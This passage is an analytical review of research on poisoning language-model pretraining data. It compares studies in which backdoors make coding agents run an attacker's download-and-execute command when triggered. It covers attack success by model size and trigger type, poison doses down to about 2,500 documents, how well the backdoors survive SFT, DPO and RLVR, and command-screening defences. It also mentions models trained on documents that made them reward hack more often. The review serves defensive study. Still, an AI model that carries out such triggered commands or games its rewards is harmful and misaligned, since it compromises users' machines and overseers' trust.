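The observed figures are all below the formula's predictions, partly because they average over seeds with very different success rates and partly because successes cluster on certain prompts. At 4B with the rare trigger, 10.5% of prompts ever produced the command, and about one attempt in six succeeded on those prompts, so fewer than two replies in 100 contained it. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the formula predicts, though they still raise the reported success rates considerably. The 4B agent with the natural trigger is dangerous whether success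 is counted per prompt or per reply, since it wrote the command about half the time.

The ranges also show how much the results depend on the seed. With the natural trigger, the worst 4B run beat the best 1.7B run, so the largest model's advantage looks solid. With the rare trigger, the worst 4B run scored 3.8%, well below the best 1.7B run and about level with the best 0.6B run. In a later run with less poison, a 1.7B model reached 20.8% with the rare trigger, higher than every 4B run in the main experiments. Hu and colleagues write that ASR rises with size in every configuration, but for demonstrations with the rare trigger it was practically zero throughout.

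### The backdoor appears after fine-tuning

The researchers tested the models after every stage. These are the 32-attempt figures for stated poison.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Natural | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Natural | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
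| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

ASR was mostly low until clean fine-tuning taught the models the test's chat format, which let them act on what they had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor even if they knew the trigger. The 30.2% at 4B is an average over seeds that differed widely before any post-training, with one at 85% and another at 1.3%.

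Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rarely seen association through post-training. But most of the difference between sizes was already there after SFT, the first point at which the test works properly, so larger models may instead have learned the association better during pretraining. They may also be better at reproducing a long string exactly. A reply counted only if it contained the attacker's address, so a small model that tried to download something from a garbled address would have counted as a failure.

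DPO changed almost nothing, but the test was mild. At 4B, DPO took 25 minutes, compared with nearly eight hours for SFT, and its peak learning rate was one fortieth as high. Its examples concerned safe conversation, which has little to do with downloading scripts. DPO can be much more effective. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during SFT worked more than 90% of the time until clean DPO deactivated it. That study measured the effect with a model that scores the quality of answers, and the backdoor apparently made answers worse in just the way that preference training corrects.

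RLVR had little effect on the natural trigger, but with the rare trigger it cut the remaining ASR by about a quarter at 4B and by more than 40% at the two smaller sizes. The remaining ASR was already small, so these reductions may be partly noise. Reinforcement learning might leave a backdoor alone because it strengthens or weakens what a model does during training, and the training tasks presumably never contained the trigger. The models didn't write the planted command on ordinary requests, so training had no bad behaviour to penalise.

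*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors added to coding agents by fine-tuning. Adding the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. A short phase of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost performance but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

Both experiments used little reinforcement learning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues write in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that AI companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning and widening the range of tasks. It is unclear whether a backdoor would survive a much longer phase with thousands of different tasks, some of which might happen to contain a natural trigger.

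### Controls, and one that is missing

The clean models never wrote the planted command, with or without a trigger. This rules out errors in scoring but shows little else, because a clean model could have written the command only by guessing the attacker's address.

The more useful control is to test the poisoned models without the trigger. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, they never wrote the command after any stage of post-training. The researchers also removed the rare trigger from its test prompts or replaced it with a neutral identifier, and the command then appeared in at most 0.06% of replies. The placement of the rare trigger mattered little. At 4B, the ASR was 10.5% when the trigger was inside surrounding material, such as a log extract or a chat message, and 12.5% when it stood alone at a random point in the request.

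The natural trigger's controls are weaker. Its test prompts are requests to set something up on a computer, and the paper's example explicitly asks the agent to use a remote set-up script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a reasonable reply to that request, so the poison only had to supply the wrong address. Hu and colleagues report no results for set-up requests with the trigger removed. A poisoned model might have learned to give the attacker's command in reply to set-up requests in general, at least sometimes. If so, the backdoor would be less precise than it appears and easier to discover by accident.

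The same difference affects the comparison between the triggers. For the rare trigger, the researchers left out tasks that involved downloading or installing anything, because such tasks might have prompted the command without the trigger. The model had to interrupt an unrelated job, such as searching for files, to run the attacker's script. The trigger and the task must each account for some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%, but the experiment can't show how much. Testing the rare trigger in set-up requests would separate the two effects.

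One clear strength of natural triggers is that an attacker wouldn't need to predict the exact text on a victim's machine. The trigger is a family of strings with a shared feature, and the models learned the general pattern. After SFT, the 4B model's ASR was 92.0% with examples that appeared nowhere in the poison and 92.2% with examples taken from it.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. Before post-training, the poisoned models' average score on five benchmarks was within one point of the clean model's at every size, for example 58.5% against 58.3% at 4B. After RLVR, the 4B agents with stated poison began their reply with the right command 67.2% of the time and matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. An exact match is a strict standard because different commands can often do the same job, but these are still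 fairly weak agents.

### Why a stated fact might outlast an example

Hu and colleagues offer one possible explanation for why the demonstrations failed. Dialogues teach a model how to respond in certain situations, and clean fine-tuning then teaches it to respond differently in those same situations. Prose teaches the model something closer to a belief about what the trigger means, and fine-tuning can teach an agent to use a terminal without correcting that belief.

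In the 2024 suite, however, dialogues planted a gibberish backdoor that survived both SFT and DPO, so demonstrations aren't always fragile. That suite's clean training data contained little that competed with the planted response, whereas tens of thousands of clean examples in the 2026 suite showed the agent how to answer command-line requests. The stated poison was also more varied than the dialogues, which may explain part of the gap. Testing the base models in the chat formats used in the poison would be a simple way to find out whether they never learned the backdoor from the demonstrations or SFT overwrote it.

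Research on harmless training gives the explanation some support. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models on documents about the values the company wants Claude to have, then compared them with models trained on the same material rewritten as chats. The models trained on documents learned the content better, and in related experiments the effect of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that models usually acquire facts from documents and learn from chats mainly how to use those facts, but they say they don't fully understand why documents work better. The advantage was also clearest on tests of knowledge and smaller on open-ended questions, which come closer to testing behaviour.

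The content of the claim probably matters too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents containing false facts, then tested how firmly the models held them. The models often used the false facts in estimates several steps removed from the original claim, and kept to them when another model argued against them. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust. An arbitrary link between a trigger and a command contradicts nothing a model has learned elsewhere, so it should be among the easier things to plant.

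There is also evidence that post-training can undo what models learn from documents. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on texts describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The texts contained no examples of reward hacking, yet it became more common in most of the models, rising in one from 4.1% to 7.2% of responses. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, including deception, and weakened the others. This suggests that a belief stated in training documents lasts mainly when nothing in post-training opposes it. The explanation could still hold for backdoors, because developers train directly against deception but have no reason to train against a trigger they don't know about.

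Pretraining documents also don't always shift a model's behaviour in the direction their content suggests. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data reduced misaligned answers after post-training to 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Adding text about badly behaved AI systems also left the model less misaligned than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

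### With less poison

The documents in this suite were only about 200 tokens long, so a poison rate of 0.1% amounts to roughly half a million of them. An attacker who had to place them all in web comments would need nearly 400 million attempts at the success rate of about 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimated.

The team lowered the rate for the 4B model with stated poison and the rare trigger, using one seed per rate.

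| Poison rate | Documents | At least one of 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The run with 2,500 documents did slightly better than the one with 20 times as many, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. The effect at the lowest rate still seems real, since 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once with the trigger and none did without it. As a practical attack it is very weak, because only about one reply in 1,400 contained the command. The table also makes the drop from 0.1% look steeper than it probably is, because it shows the best of three seeds for that rate, and the three averaged 10.5%.

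Much less is known about the natural trigger at low doses, although it was by far the more effective one. At 4B, the only other dose tested was 250 documents, the number used in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, and it had no effect. Producing a dangerous agent could therefore take anywhere between 250 and half a million documents. At 1.7B, 2,500 documents in a smaller dataset matched to the model's size gave an ASR of 0.2% after SFT and zero after RLVR. This suggests that a model of that size needs well over 2,500, though the result comes from a single run.

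### Stopping the command before it runs

Hu and colleagues discuss defences for the training data and for the deployed agent, but test neither. For the data, they suggest favouring trusted sources and screening for poison. They expect screening to be hard because stated poison reads like ordinary prose and a natural trigger doesn't look suspicious. They also argue that a filter would have to catch almost all of the poison.

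Their own results make that last claim doubtful for the rare trigger. Cutting the poison by 90% reduced the 4B model's ASR from 20.0% to 0.8%, so an imperfect filter might still have removed most of the danger. A filter could also detect the planted command, because every poisoned document has to contain the same address. Even someone who didn't know the trigger would have reason to investigate an unfamiliar address that recurs in commands across thousands of unrelated documents.

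The researchers put more weight on checking what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the attack succeeds only if the agent runs a command, and software outside the model can intercept that command. A developer could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The system could also allow only approved commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or use a second model to screen each action. These measures suit natural triggers particularly well, because deleting ordinary text from users' requests would make the agent less useful.

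Legitimate software installation also often involves downloading and running a script, so blocking all such commands would be inconvenient. People who have to approve many harmless commands may stop reading them carefully, and automated screening isn't reliable yet either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied agents with backdoors planted at several points in their development. Two models designed to screen for harmful behaviour and one defence that works on a model's weights all failed to stop the attacks.

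A fixed command is also the easiest case for a monitor. The suite doesn't show whether poisoned pretraining data could plant behaviour that adapts to its setting. Hu and colleagues are most concerned about one example of this, coding agents that insert a different subtle flaw into each program they edit. No single string would identify such an attack, and the harm might not be visible in any one action. Such behaviour might also be harder to plant, since a model can't learn it by memorising one line of text.

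Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model, but say they couldn't afford to test this. Their pipeline also lacks mid-training, a phase between pretraining and SFT in which many developers now train on a smaller selection of high-quality text. Training on billions of clean tokens in this phase might weaken a backdoor before fine-tuning could bring it out. But if some of the poisoned text were selected for this phase, the model would train on it again at a higher concentration.

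## The suites compared: amount of poison, model size and survival

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor, Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes, and Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted effect after SFT. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in many ways. The table compares six suites. Where training tokens per parameter vary with model size, the table lists the smallest model's figure first.

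| Suite | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Planted behaviour | Measure | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | 166 to 14 | Gibberish, repeating the prompt, jailbreak, false preferences | Share of gibberish, of the prompt repeated, of unsafe answers; answer probabilities | SFT, DPO | All but the jailbreak persisted at 0.1% |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135M to 1.4B | 37 to 7 | Secret response to a secret prompt | Response tokens among the 20 most probable | More text from the pretraining corpus | Worked at every size, best in the largest |
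| Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 20 (also 10 and 40 at 600M and 2B) | Gibberish | Rise in perplexity | None | 250 documents worked at every size |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 179M to 2.7B | over 1,100 to 78 | Gibberish, repeating the prompt | Difference made by the trigger | None | Both worked |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M to 1.3B | 40 | Preference for a company | Answer probabilities | SFT | At 0.1%, about 20 points before SFT and 1 to 7 after |
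| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B | 167 to 25 | Running a harmful command | At least one success in 32 replies | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Up to 92.7%, at 4B |

### What changes as the models grow

A trend with model size means something different in each design, because the researchers changed different things along with size. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. each used the same amounts of clean text and poison for all their models, so only the network grew. Souly et al. kept the number of poisoned documents constant but used more clean text for larger models, so the poison rate fell as model size increased. Graf et al. kept the poison rate constant and used more text for larger models, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest.

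The dilution formula used earlier for the 2025 suite helps to compare these designs. In it, the number of poisoned documents needed, $N$, is proportional to $D^a/P^b$, for $D$ training tokens and $P$ parameters, with $a$ for dilution and $b$ for larger models' advantage in learning. If the researchers insert $M$ documents, the attack's margin is

$$\frac{M}{N} \propto \frac{M\,P^{b}}{D^{a}}.$$

| Suite | Training tokens | Amount of poison | Poison rate | Margin grows as |
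|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | constant | constant | constant | $P^{b}$ |
| Souly and colleagues | grows with $P$ | constant | falls | $P^{b-a}$ |
| Graf and colleagues | grows with $P$ | grows with $P$ | constant | $P^{1+b-a}$ |

If $a$ and $b$ are both one quarter, making a model ten times as large would increase the margin 1.8-fold in the design used by Zhang's and Hu's teams and tenfold in Graf's, but leave it unchanged in Souly's. The same rule could therefore produce a rising trend in one suite and a flat one in another.

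The design of Graf's suite favours the attacker most in the larger models, yet at a poison rate of 0.1% the effect left after SFT was smaller in those models. The formula can't explain this trend because it covers only how well a model learns the poison. The explanation must lie in what SFT did to the planted preference or in how the team measured it.

### The smallest amounts in tokens

Some teams report the amount of poison as a rate and others as a number of documents. The lowest amounts look surprisingly similar when converted to tokens.

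| Suite | Lowest amount with a reported effect | In tokens | Effect | Lower amount that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.001% | 1 million | Clearly more gibberish than clean models after SFT and DPO | 100,000 tokens (no clear effect) |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 420,000 | Perplexity up by more than 200 after pretraining | 168,000 tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.0005% | 500,000 | Command on 1.4% of prompts after all post-training | 50,000 tokens |
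| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% | 26,000 to 520,000, depending on model size | Preference up by 3 to 11 points before SFT | None tested |

Alber and colleagues' false vaccine articles also totaled one million tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues' secret responses worked with 150,000. These results do not establish that a few hundred thousand tokens are enough to poison a model with any attack.

Part of the agreement comes from how few amounts of poison each team tested. The minimum could be anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million tokens for Zhang's gibberish, from 168,000 to 420,000 for Souly's and from 50,000 to 500,000 for Hu's command. Ranges this wide would often overlap even if the true minimums were unrelated.

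The same number of tokens can also be spread over very different numbers of documents. Half a million tokens is about 300 of Souly's documents or 2,500 of Hu's. Graf's texts average 37.5 words, perhaps 50 to 60 tokens, so half a million tokens is 8,000 to 10,000 texts. If a model learns a fixed amount from each document, these equal token counts are very different doses.

Token counts also vary because each tokenizer divides text differently. Souly and colleagues used an OpenAI tokenizer to generate at most 900 tokens of gibberish per document and added a short passage of ordinary text, but they report an average length of 1,680 tokens. Their own models' tokenizer probably split the gibberish into more pieces. Counted with the OpenAI tokenizer, the 250 documents would total only about 200,000 tokens.

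The number of gradient steps that include poison may matter instead, as Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest. Hu and colleagues trained for about 122,000 steps. If the poisoned documents are scattered at random, an average batch contains about four of them at a rate of 0.1%, so nearly every step includes some. At 0.01%, about a third of the steps do, and at 0.0005%, about 2%. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore cut the amount of poison tenfold but the number of poisoned steps only threefold. In the 4B runs with the rare trigger, the ASR fell from 20.0% to 0.8% with that reduction, so the number of poisoned steps doesn't seem to explain the result by itself either.

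The teams also set very different standards for success. Zhang and colleagues count any measurable difference from clean models as persistence, so the 1.4% in Hu's suite would qualify. *SilentCall* required an ASR of at least 90%. Only one combination in Hu's suite, stated poison with the natural trigger at 4B, reached that on average, and only when the model had 32 attempts at each prompt.

A common threshold would require different behaviours to meet their different standards of success at the same token count, even though they were learned from documents of different lengths. A fairer test would plant several behaviours in the same model, using documents of equal length, and record the amount of poison at which each behaviour first works half the time.

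### Where a trend with size can show up

ASR can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, so a trend with model size may disappear when the dose is very high or very low. At 0.1%, Zhang's gibberish attack worked up to 100% of the time, which left little room for it to work better on larger models. Hu's demonstrations with the rare trigger had an ASR of about zero at every size, so they couldn't show a trend either.

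Doses between these extremes reveal more about the effect of model size. Souly's 600M model lagged behind the larger ones with 250 documents but hardly at all with 500, and in Graf's base models the effect grew with size only at the lower poison rates. Similar results across model sizes at a high dose are therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

The suites also cover different model sizes. Most of the decline in durability in Graf's suite occurs between 65M and 709M parameters, and the other three main suites have no model below 600M. In Hu's suite, durability rises from 0.6B to 4B. The evidence is compatible with a planted effect becoming less durable as models grow to several hundred million parameters and more durable beyond that, but nobody has tested one behaviour across that whole range.

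### Does the behaviour explain the trends?

One explanation is that some behaviours require more ability. Any model can produce gibberish, but repeating a prompt or writing an attacker's exact address requires accurate copying. This would explain why results are flat for gibberish but rise for context extraction and agents.

Copying alone doesn't explain the effect of model size. The model had to write the same command for both of Hu's triggers, so better copying should have produced similar trends, but the trends differed. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are more useful than percentages here because they can keep growing as $p$ approaches 100%. With stated poison, the odds after all post-training rose about 84-fold between 0.6B and 4B for the natural trigger, but only about fivefold for the rare one. Larger models must also have been better at linking the natural trigger to the command,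 or at treating a set-up request as a cue to write it.

An automated check of the agents' commands doesn't show how much copying mattered, because it included only replies that already had the correct address. In that check, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands produced with the natural trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one would have run as written. Counting the replies in which a small model tried to run a script from a garbled address would show whether it had learned the backdoor but couldn't reproduce the address.

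The type of behaviour planted can't be the only reason the results differ for planted preferences. Zhang's and Graf's suites used similar tests, but their results differ in both the trend with model size and the strength of the effect after post-training.

The amount of poison doesn't explain that disagreement either. Zhang's team spread 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, or about one million each if the team divided them evenly. Graf's team trained a separate model for each pair of companies, so all the poison in a model promoted one preference. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, that was 52 million tokens in the 1.3B model, more than 50 times that amount. Yet the effect left after SFT averaged 2.6 points, compared with 25 points for the strongest effect in Zhang's suite.

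### Does the wording explain them?

In Hu's suite, poison written as statements worked far better than poison written as demonstrations, but with the natural trigger, both kinds worked best in the largest model.

Graf's texts without chat labels demonstrate a preference through a question and its answer, whereas Hu's prose states a general rule about what to do. These texts were Graf's closest format to ordinary prose, and they had almost no lasting effect on the two largest models, but that is only weak evidence against the advantage of stated poison. A closer comparison would be an article explaining why one aircraft maker is better than another, which Graf's team didn't test.

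The variety of the poison's wording may matter as much as its form. Hu and colleagues generated stated poison from 20 domains with 500 topics each and 50 styles, which gives 500,000 possible combinations, about as many as there were documents. Their demonstrations had 20 styles, which gives 200,000 combinations. The planted preferences in Zhang's and Graf's suites came from far fewer texts, repeated many times.

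The most varied poison survived best and the most repetitive survived worst. This fits the idea that a model learns particular sentences from repetitive poison and a general rule from varied poison. But no suite changed the variety of the poison independently. The behaviour and the post-training also differed across suites, and within Hu's suite the form of the poison changed along with its variety.

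### Do tokens per parameter explain them?

Zhang's and Hu's suites have nearly the same imbalance in training length, from about 166 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 14 or 25 in the largest. Yet gibberish was flat across model sizes in Zhang's suite, while the command became more frequent with size in Hu's, so the imbalance alone doesn't seem to determine the trend. In Graf's suite, the ratio of tokens to parameters was constant, so it can't account for the decline there.

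The imbalance could still distort the size of the trends. A small model trained on 166 tokens per parameter is much closer to its best possible performance than a 4B model trained on 25. If the larger model were trained as thoroughly, it might be more susceptible than it appears in Hu's results, or it might have more opportunity to forget the poison.

A few of Hu's runs kept the ratio at about 25 by giving smaller models less text. They showed no steady rise with size, but each setup was run only once, with the rare trigger. Repeating these runs with several seeds and the natural trigger would test this explanation using less compute than training a much larger model.

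### Does the strength of post-training explain them?

Hu's agents went through more stages of post-training than Graf's models and kept more of the planted behaviour, so the number of stages is a poor predictor of how much survives. Hu's stages also differed greatly in length. The dataset and batch sizes imply about 11,200 steps of SFT, about 220 steps of DPO, and roughly 60 batches of tasks for RLVR.

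SFT was therefore by far the longest stage. Its effect on the backdoor is also the hardest to measure in that suite, because the base models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test.

Graf and colleagues measured the preference before and after SFT, so their results are the best direct evidence on what SFT removes. The pairs of models trained on similar amounts of poison can also be compared after SFT.

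| Poisoned tokens | Model and poison rate | Effect before SFT | Effect after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58% |
| about 0.3 million | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 | 33% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
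| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 5 to 6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 5 to 6 million | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |

In all four pairs the larger model kept a smaller share, so the decline doesn't depend on larger models having been trained on more poison. More SFT relative to pretraining can't explain it either. Every model received the same SFT, so the 65M model had 20 times as much per pretraining token as the 1.3B model, yet it usually kept a larger share.

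Two explanations remain, and comparing these pairs can't separate them. Larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, which would let clean training change their answers more. Or the planted preference may have been weaker in the larger models before fine-tuning, because the larger model in each pair was trained on about ten times as much clean text. Graf's test of the base models might not detect this if they had simply memorised the poisoned sentences. Training a 65M and a 709M model on the same text, with the same poison and SFT, would separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text.

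The team also tested each preference on only 20 held-out questions and answers, so the small remaining effects are hard to compare. At the lowest poison rate, these effects don't decline steadily as model size increases.

### When later training opposes the planted behaviour

Whether a planted behaviour survives fine-tuning may depend less on the number of steps than on the training data. Fine-tuning on the opposite behaviour can remove it quickly, while fine-tuning on data that never involves the behaviour is unlikely to remove it. The table groups the evidence by what the models were fine-tuned on, and includes experiments that started from existing models.

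| Planted behaviour | Planted during | Later clean training | Does that training oppose it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | No | Survived |
| Repeating the prompt | Pretraining | SFT, DPO | Not when the trigger is present | Survived |
| Command, stated as a rule | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, RLVR | No | Survived, best at 4B |
| Command, shown in dialogues | Pretraining | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Partly, through examples of normal replies | Nearly absent |
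| Preference for a product or company | Pretraining | SFT, with or without DPO | Probably not directly | Varied between suites |
| Switching to German | Resumed pretraining of Pythia | SFT on German questions with English answers | Yes | Nearly gone |
| Compliance with harmful requests | SFT | DPO or reinforcement learning | Yes | Nearly gone |

The evidence in the gibberish row comes only from Zhang's suite. Hu and colleagues credit both Zhang's and Souly's suites with showing that pretraining poison survives SFT and DPO, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic post-training. The smallest amount of gibberish poison shown to survive is Zhang's one million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents.

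The last row comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), which fine-tuned four existing models: Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The 24,500 training examples included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the trigger to produce harmful answers more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean data with either DPO or PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF) reduced the ASR to near zero at every size.

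The contrast with Zhang's and Hu's suites is useful because all three studies took at least some of their preference data from HH-RLHF. Those data teach a model to give safe answers to harmful requests, which is the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor does. They have little to do with random characters or terminal commands, and the gibberish and command backdoors survived DPO.

Other differences could also contribute. The jailbreak came from a few dozen examples shortly before DPO, while Hu's main backdoors came from half a million documents spread through pretraining. Souly and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning in their GPT-3.5 experiment changed relatively few weights, which might have made that backdoor easier to remove, and the same could be true of the jailbreak. Hu's DPO was also very brief, at 220 steps. A direct test would be to give Hu's agents preference pairs in which the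 rejected answer downloads a script from an unfamiliar address. If the ASR fell sharply after the same number of steps, the content of the training would be the likely reason.

The 2026 post-training study describes the jailbreak as deactivated, not eliminated, because poison in the later stage brought it back. The strongest evidence comes from PPO, where poisoning only the preference data had almost no effect, even with 5% of the pairs altered, but poisoning the SFT data as well produced a working backdoor in the three larger models. The same combination did not produce one in the 1.7B model, which is another hint that greater model capacity helps some backdoors.

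In these experiments, however, the researchers gave the second dose during preference training, without first cleaning the model. They came closest to testing whether a backdoor could be revived after cleaning when they trained Llama with poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO on poisoned preferences. The backdoor did not return. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more of it than the word "deactivated" suggests, although a different attack might still have revived what was left.

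Graf's results are the main problem for the idea that planted behaviours survive when nothing opposes them. The SFT data covered general chat and safety, and presumably seldom compared Boeing with Airbus, yet most of the planted preference disappeared. The lack of a trigger may explain this. Ordinary conversations rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so training on them may leave the model's response to it unchanged. A preference without a trigger depends on how the model answers comparisons in general, which chat training can change without mentioning either company. But the preferences in Zhang's suite had no trigger either, and some survived both SFT and DPO. Swapping the two suites' post-training data would show whether the fine-tuning or the poison causes the difference.
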